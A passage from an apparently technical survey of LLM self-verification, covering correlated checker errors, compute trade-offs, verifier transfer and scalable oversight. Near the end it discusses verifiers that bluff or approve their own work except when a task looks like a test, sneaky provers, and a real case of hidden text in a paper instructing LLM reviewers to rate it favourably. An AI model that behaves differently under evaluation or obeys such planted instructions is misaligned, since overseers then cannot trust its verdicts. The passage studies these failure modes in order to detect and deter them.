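With $p=0.6$, $a=0.9$, $b=0.4$, $f=0.2$ and $h=0.1$, revision raises accuracy from 60% to 64.2%. Replacing each rejected solution with a fresh attempt that has the same 60% chance of being correct would raise it to 72%. Revision is better only when the critique gives the solver a better chance than starting again. This is more likely on hard problems, where a fresh attempt nearly always fails. The gains that Wu and Raghunathan found over 20 rounds on such problems are consistent with this.

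Repeatedly checking and revising a solution uses many more tokens than a single pass. When Huang, Tang and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 IMO, a single pass used 129,000 tokens, weighted by price. Revising after 12 identical checks used 1.31 million, and the progressive checks, which led to the highest score, used 985,000. On a second set of 12 competition problems, accuracy rose over the rounds, although some revisions replaced correct solutions with wrong ones.

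### Checking the same solution again

Pessimistic verification, which accepts a solution only if it passes every check, works best when the checks are independent. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the solution is right by $a/b$. After $k$ passes, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

$$\frac{pa^k}{pa^k+(1-p)b^k}.$$

Take the solver that is right 20% of the time, with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$. One check gives 36%. Four give

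$$\frac{0.2\times0.9^4}{0.2\times0.9^4+0.8\times0.4^4}=\frac{0.131}{0.131+0.020}\approx86\%.$$

The price is that 34% of the correct solutions fail at least one check.

Almost all of this gain depends on the checks erring independently. If the four checks always return the same verdict, the last three add nothing and the figure stays at 36%. A blind spot shared by all four checks is harmful even when it covers only some of the wrong solutions. In the middle rows of this table, some wrong solutions fool every check, and the checks err independently on everything else. In every row, a single check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones.

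| Relation between the checks | Accepted solutions that are right, after four checks |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 86% |
| 10% of wrong solutions fool every check | 60% |
| 30% of wrong solutions fool every check | 35% |
| All four verdicts always agree | 36% |

In the third row, four checks do slightly worse than one. Each extra check discards some correct solutions by accident, while most of the wrong solutions that passed the first check also pass the rest.

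Real checks by one model seem much closer to the bottom of the table than the top, though most of the measurements come from untrained judges. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of 774 agents with incomplete work had admitted that it was incomplete. It judged each case eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This doesn't measure shared errors, because a judge that is always right would also agree with itself, but it does mean that repeating the check can change few verdicts. The judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) was less consistent. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and most of the improvement came from the first few repeats.

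*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error overlap of 0.78 between repeated checks by one model and 0.32 between checks by different model families. These figures should be treated with caution because the correlation coefficients reported with them show the opposite pattern. The paper's simulation gives a clearer result. A majority vote over five checks improved accuracy by 11 points when errors were independent, but did not improve it when errors were fully shared.

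Using different models helps less than one might hope. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the number of independent votes they are worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine different models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their nine votes were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as all nine together, or better.

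Asking a second model can still help more than asking the first model again. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) examined mathematics problems on which the vote was close. Another sample from the same model added nothing, while a sample from a different model added 24.2 points. But when the two models swapped roles, adding the second model subtracted 11.2 points. Each result rests on fewer than 60 close votes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in code and documents. One review by the original model and one by a different model found more of these errors than two reviews by the original model. The second model's skill may explain part of that difference.

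Another problem with self-verification is that the verifier's errors depend on the solver's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than each other's, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its mistakes were.

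### More solutions or more checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared verification with majority voting at equal computation. If a verdict takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ verdicts each cost

$$C=S(1+\lambda V),$$

measured in solutions. Their trained verifiers used up to twice as many tokens as the solver, so $\lambda=2$. Eight solutions with 32 verdicts each then cost as much as 520 solutions put to a vote.

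The same model generated solutions and verified them, in most cases after separate fine-tuning for verification, and the final answer was chosen by best-of-N selection. The table shows how much more computation verification needed than voting did at its best.

| Model | Problems | To match voting | For the gain shown | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
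| The same | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

So voting works better at small compute budgets, and verification works better only once voting has stopped improving, which happened at around 128 solutions for the Llama 8B model on MATH. Adding votes eventually stops helping for the same reason as adding checks, which is that a model tends to repeat its own errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, making 30 answers worth about 1.1 independent ones.

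The gains in the table are less certain than the compute figures, since Singhi and colleagues used only 128 MATH problems, on which 3.8% is at most about five problems. A weighted vote is a middle option that uses both agreement among the solver's answers and the verifier's scores, so it might be worthwhile at a smaller compute budget than best-of-N.

To reach the same accuracy, the trained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model with only a prompt. As the compute budget $C$ grows, the best number of solutions rises in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of verdicts per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best allocation has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

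The benefit of verification also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that it helped more in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than in general knowledge and science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Singhi and colleagues' one science test fits this pattern. On its graduate-level questions, the 70-billion-parameter model used 256 times as much computation as voting to gain 2.5%, which is one or two problems out of 64.

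Chen and colleagues (2026) report a result more favourable to trained self-verifiers: adding a trained model's verdicts on its own solutions to the majority vote improved accuracy. This doesn't settle whether verdicts are the better use of a fixed budget, because each one takes another response, so the fair comparison is with a vote over more solutions. But verdict training also shortened the solutions. On MATH500, the 7B model could generate three solutions for a vote with the tokens that the model trained on solving used for one.

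### Which method for which problem

On easy problems, where the solver is right more often than not, a vote over a few solutions is usually enough to choose the answer. The verifier's verdicts add little to that choice, and a single verdict is more useful for deciding whether to warn the user that the answer may be wrong.

A trained verifier can change the result on harder problems, where the correct answer may turn up regularly without being the most common. On the hardest level of MATH, Singhi and colleagues' verifier improved on voting by up to 30% (relative). A sensible default is to take a weighted vote and to sample more solutions before sampling more verdicts on each. Selection becomes unreliable if the solver is right only 2% of the time. The example verifier's accepted solutions would then be right 4% of the time after one check and 34% after four independent checks. In that case,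 a loop with useful critiques, a stronger solver or no answer is a better choice.

Sampled proofs and long programs are rarely identical, so a system can't choose among them by majority vote, and Singhi and colleagues' case for voting doesn't apply. The system has to rank the solutions, for instance with a pairwise tournament, or accept only a solution that passes every check, as in DeepSeek's 64-check search. Identical checks tend to repeat the same mistake, so extra computation should go to different kinds of checks, such as checking separate parts of a proof, running tests, or using a capable model from another family.

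## Whether trained verification carries over to tasks without automatic checkers

People would most like a reliable verifier for work such as medical advice, legal analysis or essays, where no program can tell a good response from a bad one. Yet nearly all the verifiers described so far trained on tasks with an answer key, a test suite or expert labels. Papers often claim that the skill "generalises", but they use the word for four different changes:

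- The problems get harder but stay of the same kind, as when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' verifier moved from grade-school problems to competition mathematics.
- The solutions come from another solver, as when Chen and colleagues' models judged solutions by a DeepSeek model.
- The subject changes, but each question still has a right answer, as in a move from mathematics to chemistry.
- The task has no single right answer, and a response counts as good if it satisfies a rubric or if people prefer it.

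A verifier's success with harder problems, new solvers or new subjects is only weak evidence that it will work on tasks judged by rubric or opinion. It can check a definite answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, but it can't check an essay that way.

It also matters whether researchers reuse a trained verifier or only its training method. Wu and Raghunathan's gains in science came from training again on science questions with reference solutions. Where nobody can supply such references, a verifier has to work without further training, and the results already described are mixed. Mahdavi and colleagues' verifier for proofs became no more precise on problems with numerical answers. RLCR's stated probabilities stayed better than an ordinary model's on unfamiliar tasks, but they were still poorly calibrated.

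### Reusing a verifier on a new kind of task

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reuse directly. Their verifier reads the record of an agent's thoughts, actions and results, decides whether anything went wrong, and identifies the step where it did. They started from successful records in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied tasks (where the agent acts in a physical or simulated environment). To make a faulty copy of a record, they changed one step and had a language model continue from there. The faults included wrong actions, pointless detours and carrying on after the task was finished. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they could label the error without asking an expert.

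They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the other four fields and tested it on embodied tasks. The table gives the model's F1 score for verdicts, averaged over faulty and faultless records, and the share of errors it located. An error counted as located only if the model named the exact step and described the error in roughly the right words.

| Training | Verdicts (F1) | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 11.5% |
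| The other four fields | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| With embodied tasks included | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Training on other fields gave 94% of the available improvement in verdicts, but only 65% of the improvement in finding the error. Verdicts may have carried over so well partly because each faulty record ends with text from the model that continued it, while the faultless records are originals. A verifier that detected the change of author would do well in any field without understanding the task. The experiment also held out only one field, and none of the faults were an agent's own mistakes.

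In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that an image verifier's verdicts generalised better than its explanations. The verifier decides whether an image matches a description and, if not, explains the mismatch. They tested it on 3,594 questions covering 16 tasks, with equal numbers of matches and mismatches.

In a first experiment, four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, were trained with a reward for correct verdicts. One copy practised judging which objects an image contains, another their attributes, and another their positions, while the fourth practised on mazes. Training on objects also improved verdicts on attributes, positions and screenshots of user interfaces, and training on attributes or positions had similarly broad benefits. Training on mazes helped with almost nothing else, and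 the other three kinds of training did little for mazes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the maze data's plain line drawings, which have little in common with photographs. They also conclude that visual reasoning tasks differ too much for one to help with another. A single maze dataset can't show whether the drawings or the reasoning caused the poor transfer. They later trained separate verifiers for mazes and robotics on data from those tasks, which tests the method again but not whether a verifier trained on one task works on another.

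Their main verifier trained on 28,000 examples, mostly of errors in objects, attributes and relations. Its verdict accuracy on the whole test rose from 57.0% to 65.3%. The table breaks this result down, using averages of the published scores for each task. The last two columns count a correct rejection only if GPT-4.1 judged that the explanation matched the known error.

| Tasks | Verdict, before | Verdict, after | Verdict and explanation, before | Verdict and explanation, after |
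|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes and positions | 54.2% | 72.7% | 52.4% | 70.0% |
| The other 13 | 57.6% | 63.5% | 52.3% | 52.6% |

On the 13 tasks further from the training data, the accuracy gain almost disappears when a rejection counts as correct only if it gives the right reason. In robotics, verdict accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.8%, but accuracy fell from 62.7% to 42.4% when the right reason was also required. The reward covered only the verdict, so this verifier's criticism would be a poor guide for revision in an unfamiliar field.

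The same verifier did help with images from new generators. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used it to criticise images by Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1, and each generator then edited its own images, for up to ten rounds. On T2I-ReasonBench, a test of images that require some reasoning, Qwen-Image scored 55.5 alone, 57.4 with the untrained verifier and 59.2 with the trained one. For GPT-Image-1, the scores were 76.8, 77.8 and 79.3. The generator stayed the same in each comparison, so the higher scores with the trained verifier must come from better verdicts or criticism.

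### When a useful verifier stops being useful

A verifier can be a good source of training rewards on one task and a bad one on another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows how easily researchers could miss this difference. In the paper's setup, a model writes four answers to a question about an image, and a Gemini model scores them without seeing the correct answer. The first model is then trained with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

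On MathVista, a set of math questions about images, this raised accuracy from 65.4% to 75.0% on the questions used in training and from 65.0% to 73.0% on unseen ones. Lin then applied the method to MMMU, which has exam questions in 30 subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over six combinations of three Qwen models and two Gemini verifiers. The final grades came from answer keys.

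| Source of the preferences | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's scores | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Gemini's scores, only if the preferred answer scores at least 0.9 | +5.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Answer key | +6.7 points | +0.8 points |

The method appeared to work on the training questions, but even true labels barely improved the held-out score (last row), so the verifier was only part of the problem. The 700 training questions probably had too little in common with the 200 held-out ones. Gemini's errors lowered the score by about two more points, which is only a few questions, although the filtered preferences beat the unfiltered ones in all six combinations.

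Lin separates the two causes by comparing the directions in which different labels would move the model's weights. Let $g_V$ be the update from the verifier's preferences, $g_P$ the update that correct preferences would give on the same questions, and $g_Q$ the update that correct preferences would give on held-out questions. Then

$$F=\cos(g_V,g_P),\qquad T=\cos(g_P,g_Q).$$

$F$ is high when the verifier teaches the right lesson about the training questions, and $T$ is high when that lesson also applies elsewhere. In the worst case the two angles add up, so a small update is sure to help on held-out questions if

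$$\arccos F+\arccos T<90^\circ.$$

On MathVista, $F$ was 0.76 and $T$ was 0.78, which correspond to angles of about 41° and 39° and a sum below 90°. In one MMMU run, $T$ was only 0.31, or 72°, so the verifier's error had to be under 18° to keep the sum below 90°. The verifier's update in that run pointed slightly away from the held-out direction, with a cosine of −0.13.

Both quantities require correct labels, so neither can serve as a warning on a task without them. Lin also used Gemini without training it to verify, so the experiment is evidence about how far a verifier's usefulness extends, but not about whether training would extend it. It does suggest that success on checkable tasks is a poor reason to trust a verifier's rewards on uncheckable ones.

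### Comparing with a written reference

One way to extend verification is to have an expert write a reference answer in prose and train a verifier to compare responses with it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 60.3% of the mathematics exam questions it checked, and 45.4% of those across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could match.

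To build their verifier, Su and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 questions by reinforcement learning, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with the reference answers. They then fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier, on the resulting 160,000 labelled comparisons. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and only the last step of the response, and answers yes or no. Its probability for that answer can serve as a graded reward.

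They then used this verifier to train new solvers. The table shows the accuracy of solvers trained with different rewards, all using the same algorithm and yes-or-no scores. The verifier's training did not use the datasets in the last two columns.

| Source of the reward | School mathematics | College subjects | NaturalReasoning | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for the reference in the answer | 58.5% | 26.3% | 29.4% | 33.9% |
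| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.6% | 28.4% | – | – |
| Trained 7B verifier | 63.0% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 44.0% |

Su and colleagues reused the verifier unchanged on the last two datasets, and it beat the rule by about ten points on each. But a rule that looks for an exact piece of text will reject most correct answers in prose, so almost any competent verifier should beat it. An untrained 7-billion-parameter verifier would have been a better comparison. Su and colleagues did try one in school mathematics, where the solver reached 58.8% with the untrained verifier and about 62.5% with the trained one. That is reasonable indirect evidence that training improved the judging, but it comes from a subject the verifier was trained on.

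Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also supplied the final grades, and the verifier had learned to imitate its judgments. A solver could therefore score well by exploiting quirks in grading that the two models share. Su and colleagues found that Qwen's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

This kind of verifier replaces the answer-matching program and makes reinforcement learning possible in more subjects, but it can't judge a response without a known reference answer.

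### Cheap judges for health, finance and law

A rubric removes the need for a reference answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with rubrics for medical, financial and legal questions. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the verifier finds it satisfied and 0 otherwise, the medical reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jv_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}.$$

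Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication, and −4 for ruling out a heart attack. A response that recommends an ambulance but rules out a heart attack earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

Different language models, with no extra training as verifiers, judged the criteria during training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained models' responses, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the hard questions of HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The middle column gives each verifier's F1 agreement with the three graders.

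| Verifier during training | Agreement with the graders | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.76 | 0.08 |

In finance and law, an inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, produced at least 87% of the improvement that the best verifier did. Gemma costs about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude under the final grading procedure. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, and most comparisons use single runs. The financial and legal responses also grew until many reached the length limit, so some of the improvement there may reflect longer responses scoring higher.

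Training Qwen3-8B on its own verdicts halved its score, even though it agreed with the graders as often as Gemma 4 26B did. Blind spots shared by the solver and verifier can't fully explain the drop, because training on Qwen3-8B's verdicts also lowered the scores of the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Plesner and colleagues don't know the cause. Overall agreement may hide the errors that matter most in training, since GRPO depends on how a verifier ranks responses to the same question, and F1 measures neither the ranking nor the weights.

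These results concern how well models write when a judge rewards them. No verifier learned to judge better, and no person graded the final responses. Two reviewers checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but in a separate test the three graders all agreed on only 81.5% of the criteria.

### What practice on checkable tasks leaves out

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on checkable tasks helps with open-ended ones, and the reverse. All runs used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, but they differed in which prompts they used and where the reward came from. One reward came from matching answers with a key. Another came from a preference model, trained on human preferences, that scored whole responses without seeing a reference answer. The table shows four results for Qwen3-4B-Base. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and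 the last two columns show how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended responses to another model's.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation | Preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

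Conversation training helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training did much less for conversation. Mathematics and programming were graded with answer keys and tests, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the open-ended benchmarks. When Yin and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, conversation training still led, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13. The advantage of conversation training therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

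A solver's improvement is weak evidence about its verifier, so the preference model may not be a good verifier of mathematics even though its rewards worked nearly as well as an answer key. Plesner and colleagues cite an experiment in which an earlier Qwen model improved at mathematics even with random rewards. Later work attributed that improvement to a side effect of clipping and to test problems in the model's earlier training data. Yin and colleagues measured only what the models wrote and did not test how well the models judged.

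Their result still gives some reason to doubt that practice on checkable tasks teaches a model what makes an open-ended response good. That doubt applies to Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was trained with a self-critique reward. The model judges its own open-ended responses, and the judge keeps training on checkable tasks. Outside labels therefore keep correcting some of its verdicts, as the labelled anchors do in Soft-SVeRL, which should make the judge less likely to collapse into approving everything. But those labels can correct only the standards that the two kinds of task share. A judge can learn from answer keys to spot a false calculation in a business plan, but not to recognize that the plan is dull or impractical.

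Better open-ended responses from such a system wouldn't show that its judging had improved, since Gemma's fixed verdicts also produced better responses. A direct test would have the judge rank the same open-ended responses before and after its training on checkable tasks, and compare both rankings with people's. Comparing the trained judge with one that had the same amount of training on open-ended preferences would show how much of the skill had carried over.

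## Whether self-verification could supervise work that people cannot check

People can check a verifier's rankings against their own only if they can rank the responses themselves, and often they can't. For example, few mathematicians could follow a new thousand-page proof, and fewer would have the time. The proposal is to train a verifier on tasks that have correctness labels, measure its errors there, and then rely on its verdicts on tasks that people can neither solve nor grade. People could use those verdicts to choose solutions or to reward a solver in training.

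If a verifier accepts half of a solver's solutions to problems that nobody can grade, either column of this table could be true.

| | Reliable verifier | Unreliable verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's accuracy | 50% | 20% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10% | 40% |
| All solutions accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 90% | 36% |

The user sees only the fourth row. To believe the first column, the user has to assume that the error rates from the labelled tasks still hold, or find other evidence.

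### Is judging still easier on the hardest problems?

The main hope is that judging a solution takes less ability than finding it, so a verifier could be reliable on problems its solver usually fails. However, Song and colleagues' Sudoku result suggests that a model's familiarity with a kind of check matters more than the check's theoretical difficulty, and research problems are unfamiliar almost by definition.

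The verifiers that Pan and colleagues trained did worse as problems got harder. Their Qwen3-1.7B model judged its own solutions with 81.2% accuracy on MATH500 but only 48.9% on AIME 2024, where it solved 9.8% of the problems at the first attempt. Rejecting every solution would have been about 90% accurate. Even if the model misjudged all its correct solutions, it must have accepted at least 46% of its wrong ones, unless some responses contained no usable verdict. This is a small model, but it judged poorly on the same problems it struggled to solve, and the proposal requires reliable judgment on such problems.

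### Pointing out errors to people

A verifier could also help people grade solutions. Finding an error in a long solution is hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out may be easy. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their critiques seemed to leave out some of the flaws they could detect, because the models could recognise a bad summary more often than they could explain what was wrong with it.

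McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to train on. The resulting critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

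In later studies, Wu and Raghunathan's trained critiques helped a solver revise its work, but GPT-5.5 sometimes rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reasons in Kong and colleagues' test. A person can often discard a false objection after checking it.

A false acceptance is much harder to catch because the verifier raises no objection for a person to check. The person has to search the whole solution or trust the verdict. Critiques therefore help most with errors the verifier can already find, and the proposal's success depends on how many it misses. People must also be able to read the solution closely enough to confirm an objection.

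### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the proposal on problems with known answers. They trained verifiers to score solution steps on the three easiest of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels, then used them on the two hardest. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH500 when the verifier helped to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the verifier's rewards reached 34.0%.

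Those scores are out of date, since Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model later scored 74.7% with single attempts. But when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues moved from grade-school to competition mathematics, they again found that a verifier can be useful on harder problems than it trained on. Wu and Raghunathan showed that even a small trained verifier can guide a larger solver.

In all this work, though, the hard problems are only moderately harder than the easy ones and have the same kind of short answer. A verifier can be useful for ranking solutions and still accept too many wrong ones for people to rely on its approval. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite also missed far more errors from strong solvers than from weak ones, and people would want to supervise the strong ones.

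### When solver and verifier share a false belief

CoVerRL, a method from Pan and colleagues, is useful for studying beliefs that the solver and verifier share, because all its labels come from the model's own most common answers.

Suppose 20 of the model's 32 attempts at the gift-bag problem give 18, 11 give the correct 24, and one gives 32. Unless the verifier rejects the majority answer, training rewards the solver for answering 18 and the verifier for accepting it, while the 11 correct attempts earn no reward for accuracy. If 24 were the rarest answer, training would reward the verifier for rejecting it.

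Without a verifier, the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80% as the model's answers became more alike, which Pan and colleagues call the consensus trap. CoVerRL kept the share above 90%, and its accuracy after revision was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher on average, depending on the model. These results depended on training the verifier. With Qwen3-1.7B's verifier frozen, the solver scored 64.6% on MATH500, about the same as with majority voting alone, compared with 71.9% when the verifier kept learning.

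A model can learn to reject its own majority answers even when its training labels are based on those answers. This is probably because the majority is usually right on these problems, so the verifier learns from them to recognise faulty steps and can then notice the same faults in a wrong majority answer. This works for slips, but it wouldn't work for a misconception that affects every solution, because no label would contradict it.

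How often the majority is right therefore matters a great deal. By the end of training, the verifier rejected nearly half of the wrong majority answers and about 5% of the right ones. Combined with the share of correct labels that remained after filtering, these rates imply that the majority was right on roughly 79% of problems. If it had been right on only 20%, the same verifier would have left

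$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.5}\approx32\%$$

of the labels correct. That is optimistic, since the verifier would probably also be worse on such problems.

The usual reply is to take the verifier from a different model family. This should remove some shared beliefs, but as with repeated checks, different models make many of the same errors. Researchers could use existing models to measure how many misconceptions they share on hard problems.

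### Errors that graders miss

Expert labels reflect the experts' blind spots. As with other systematic label errors, if experts miss a certain kind of error more than half the time, rewarding the verifier for matching their verdicts teaches it to accept that kind of error, even if it could have found it.

This does little harm on easy tasks, where experts catch most errors. On tasks at the edge of their ability, experts probably miss subtle errors most often, and those are the errors a supervisor would most need to catch.

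A verifier may nevertheless do better than its graders if the errors they catch teach it to check carefully in general. When Gemini 3 Pro rejected proofs that human graders had passed, Huang, Tang and colleagues mostly agreed with Gemini, so language models can find some errors that graders miss. But Gemini may not have learned to judge proofs from graders like these, so the result doesn't show that training on imperfect labels produces a verifier better than its graders. An experiment could settle that too.

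### When approval pays

A model might also approve its own work because approval benefits it. Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff because their training rewarded it. A more capable model might judge accurately when a task looks like a test and approve its own work on all other tasks. Good results on labelled tasks would then be no evidence of its accuracy on unlabelled ones.

Solutions can also contain text meant to influence the verifier, and people already put such text in papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a figure that contained an instruction for any language model to review the paper favourably. The instruction was hidden in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

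An obvious defence is to audit some verdicts at random. Say that approving a wrong solution earns 1 if nobody audits it and costs $L$ if somebody does, which happens with probability $q$. The approval then earns $(1-q)-qL$ on average, so it stops paying when

$$L>\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If auditors check one verdict in 20, the penalty has to exceed 19. Penalties that large can have their own drawbacks, such as the blanket refusal that Bottman and Oblomkov saw.

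The defence also needs an auditor who can eventually find out whether a solution is right, so it suits work that takes a lot of resources to check but fails when checking is impossible. People often conflate these two cases when they argue about self-verification, but the first is much more common, and the proposal looks far better there.

Whether models report strategically and whether audits deter them are also empirical questions, but we can't answer them by collecting more verdicts from the same verifier. The table at the start of this section shows why, and Moya and colleagues proved a similar limit for training logs.

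### Training against a deceptive opponent

Every reply so far relies on something outside the verifier that still separates right solutions from wrong ones, such as labels on a random sample of tasks, code execution, or formal proof checking. Models from a different family provide a weaker check.

Prover–verifier games try to make solutions easier to check, so that a weaker but better understood verifier can be relied on to check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model plays two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. As the helpful prover it writes correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and as the sneaky prover it writes convincing wrong ones. The verifier learns to tell them apart, and both models train in repeated rounds.

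Over the training rounds, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the verifier's resistance to deception didn't carry over to people. Training for clarity also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the legibility tax.

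Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by training for correctness and checkability separately. They first train a solver to be correct, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and is given the true answer so that it can avoid it.

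They want the translator $\tau$ and verifier $v$ to satisfy two conditions. For a problem $x$ and solver's solution $s$,

$$\tau(s)\text{ correct}\implies v(x,\tau(s))=1,\qquad z'\text{ wrong}\implies v(x,z')=0\text{ for every }z'.$$

Completeness, the first condition, means that the verifier never wrongly rejects the translator's work, and soundness, the second, means that it never wrongly accepts anything that anyone could write. In the game, the verifier moves first and the translators respond. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold and the translator keeps the solver's answers.

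The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available to choose, an assumption that is in doubt for work beyond the verifier's ability. Actual training also stops well short of an equilibrium. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions than it did in the first, but it still found them.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, again on grade-school mathematics. The solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee caution that this model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain much of its low score. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

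Both games also need correct answers to train the verifier. They could help with harder work only if the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to that work, which neither experiment measures.

### Outputs that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, get a real guarantee by not training the verifier at all. Their verifier $V$ is a fixed algorithm that somebody has already proved sound. The model gives an output and then has to convince $V$, possibly by answering several questions. Soundness means that

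$$\Pr[V\text{ accepts output }y\text{ for input }x]\le s$$

for every input, every wrong output and every model, where $s$ is a small number. A model that has learned nothing, or that tries to deceive, can't do better than this.

They trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 36, the model answers 12 and supplies the multipliers 1 and −2. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that $1\times84-2\times36=12$. Any common divisor of 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so none can be larger. If the model answered 6, no multipliers would work, because any sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12.

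The model can learn to prove its answers to the verifier $V$ by imitating proofs that $V$ accepts, or by reinforcement learning on $V$'s decisions. The guarantee for the model is weaker than the one for the verifier. Training can make it likely that the model proves its answer for a typical input, but the model may fail to prove some correct answers.

In theory, suitable verifiers exist for a very wide range of computational problems, though producing the proofs may take impractical amounts of computation. The method only works for tasks with an exact mathematical definition of a correct output, which medical advice and business plans lack. Where it applies, people don't need to trust the model or be able to solve the problem.

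### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

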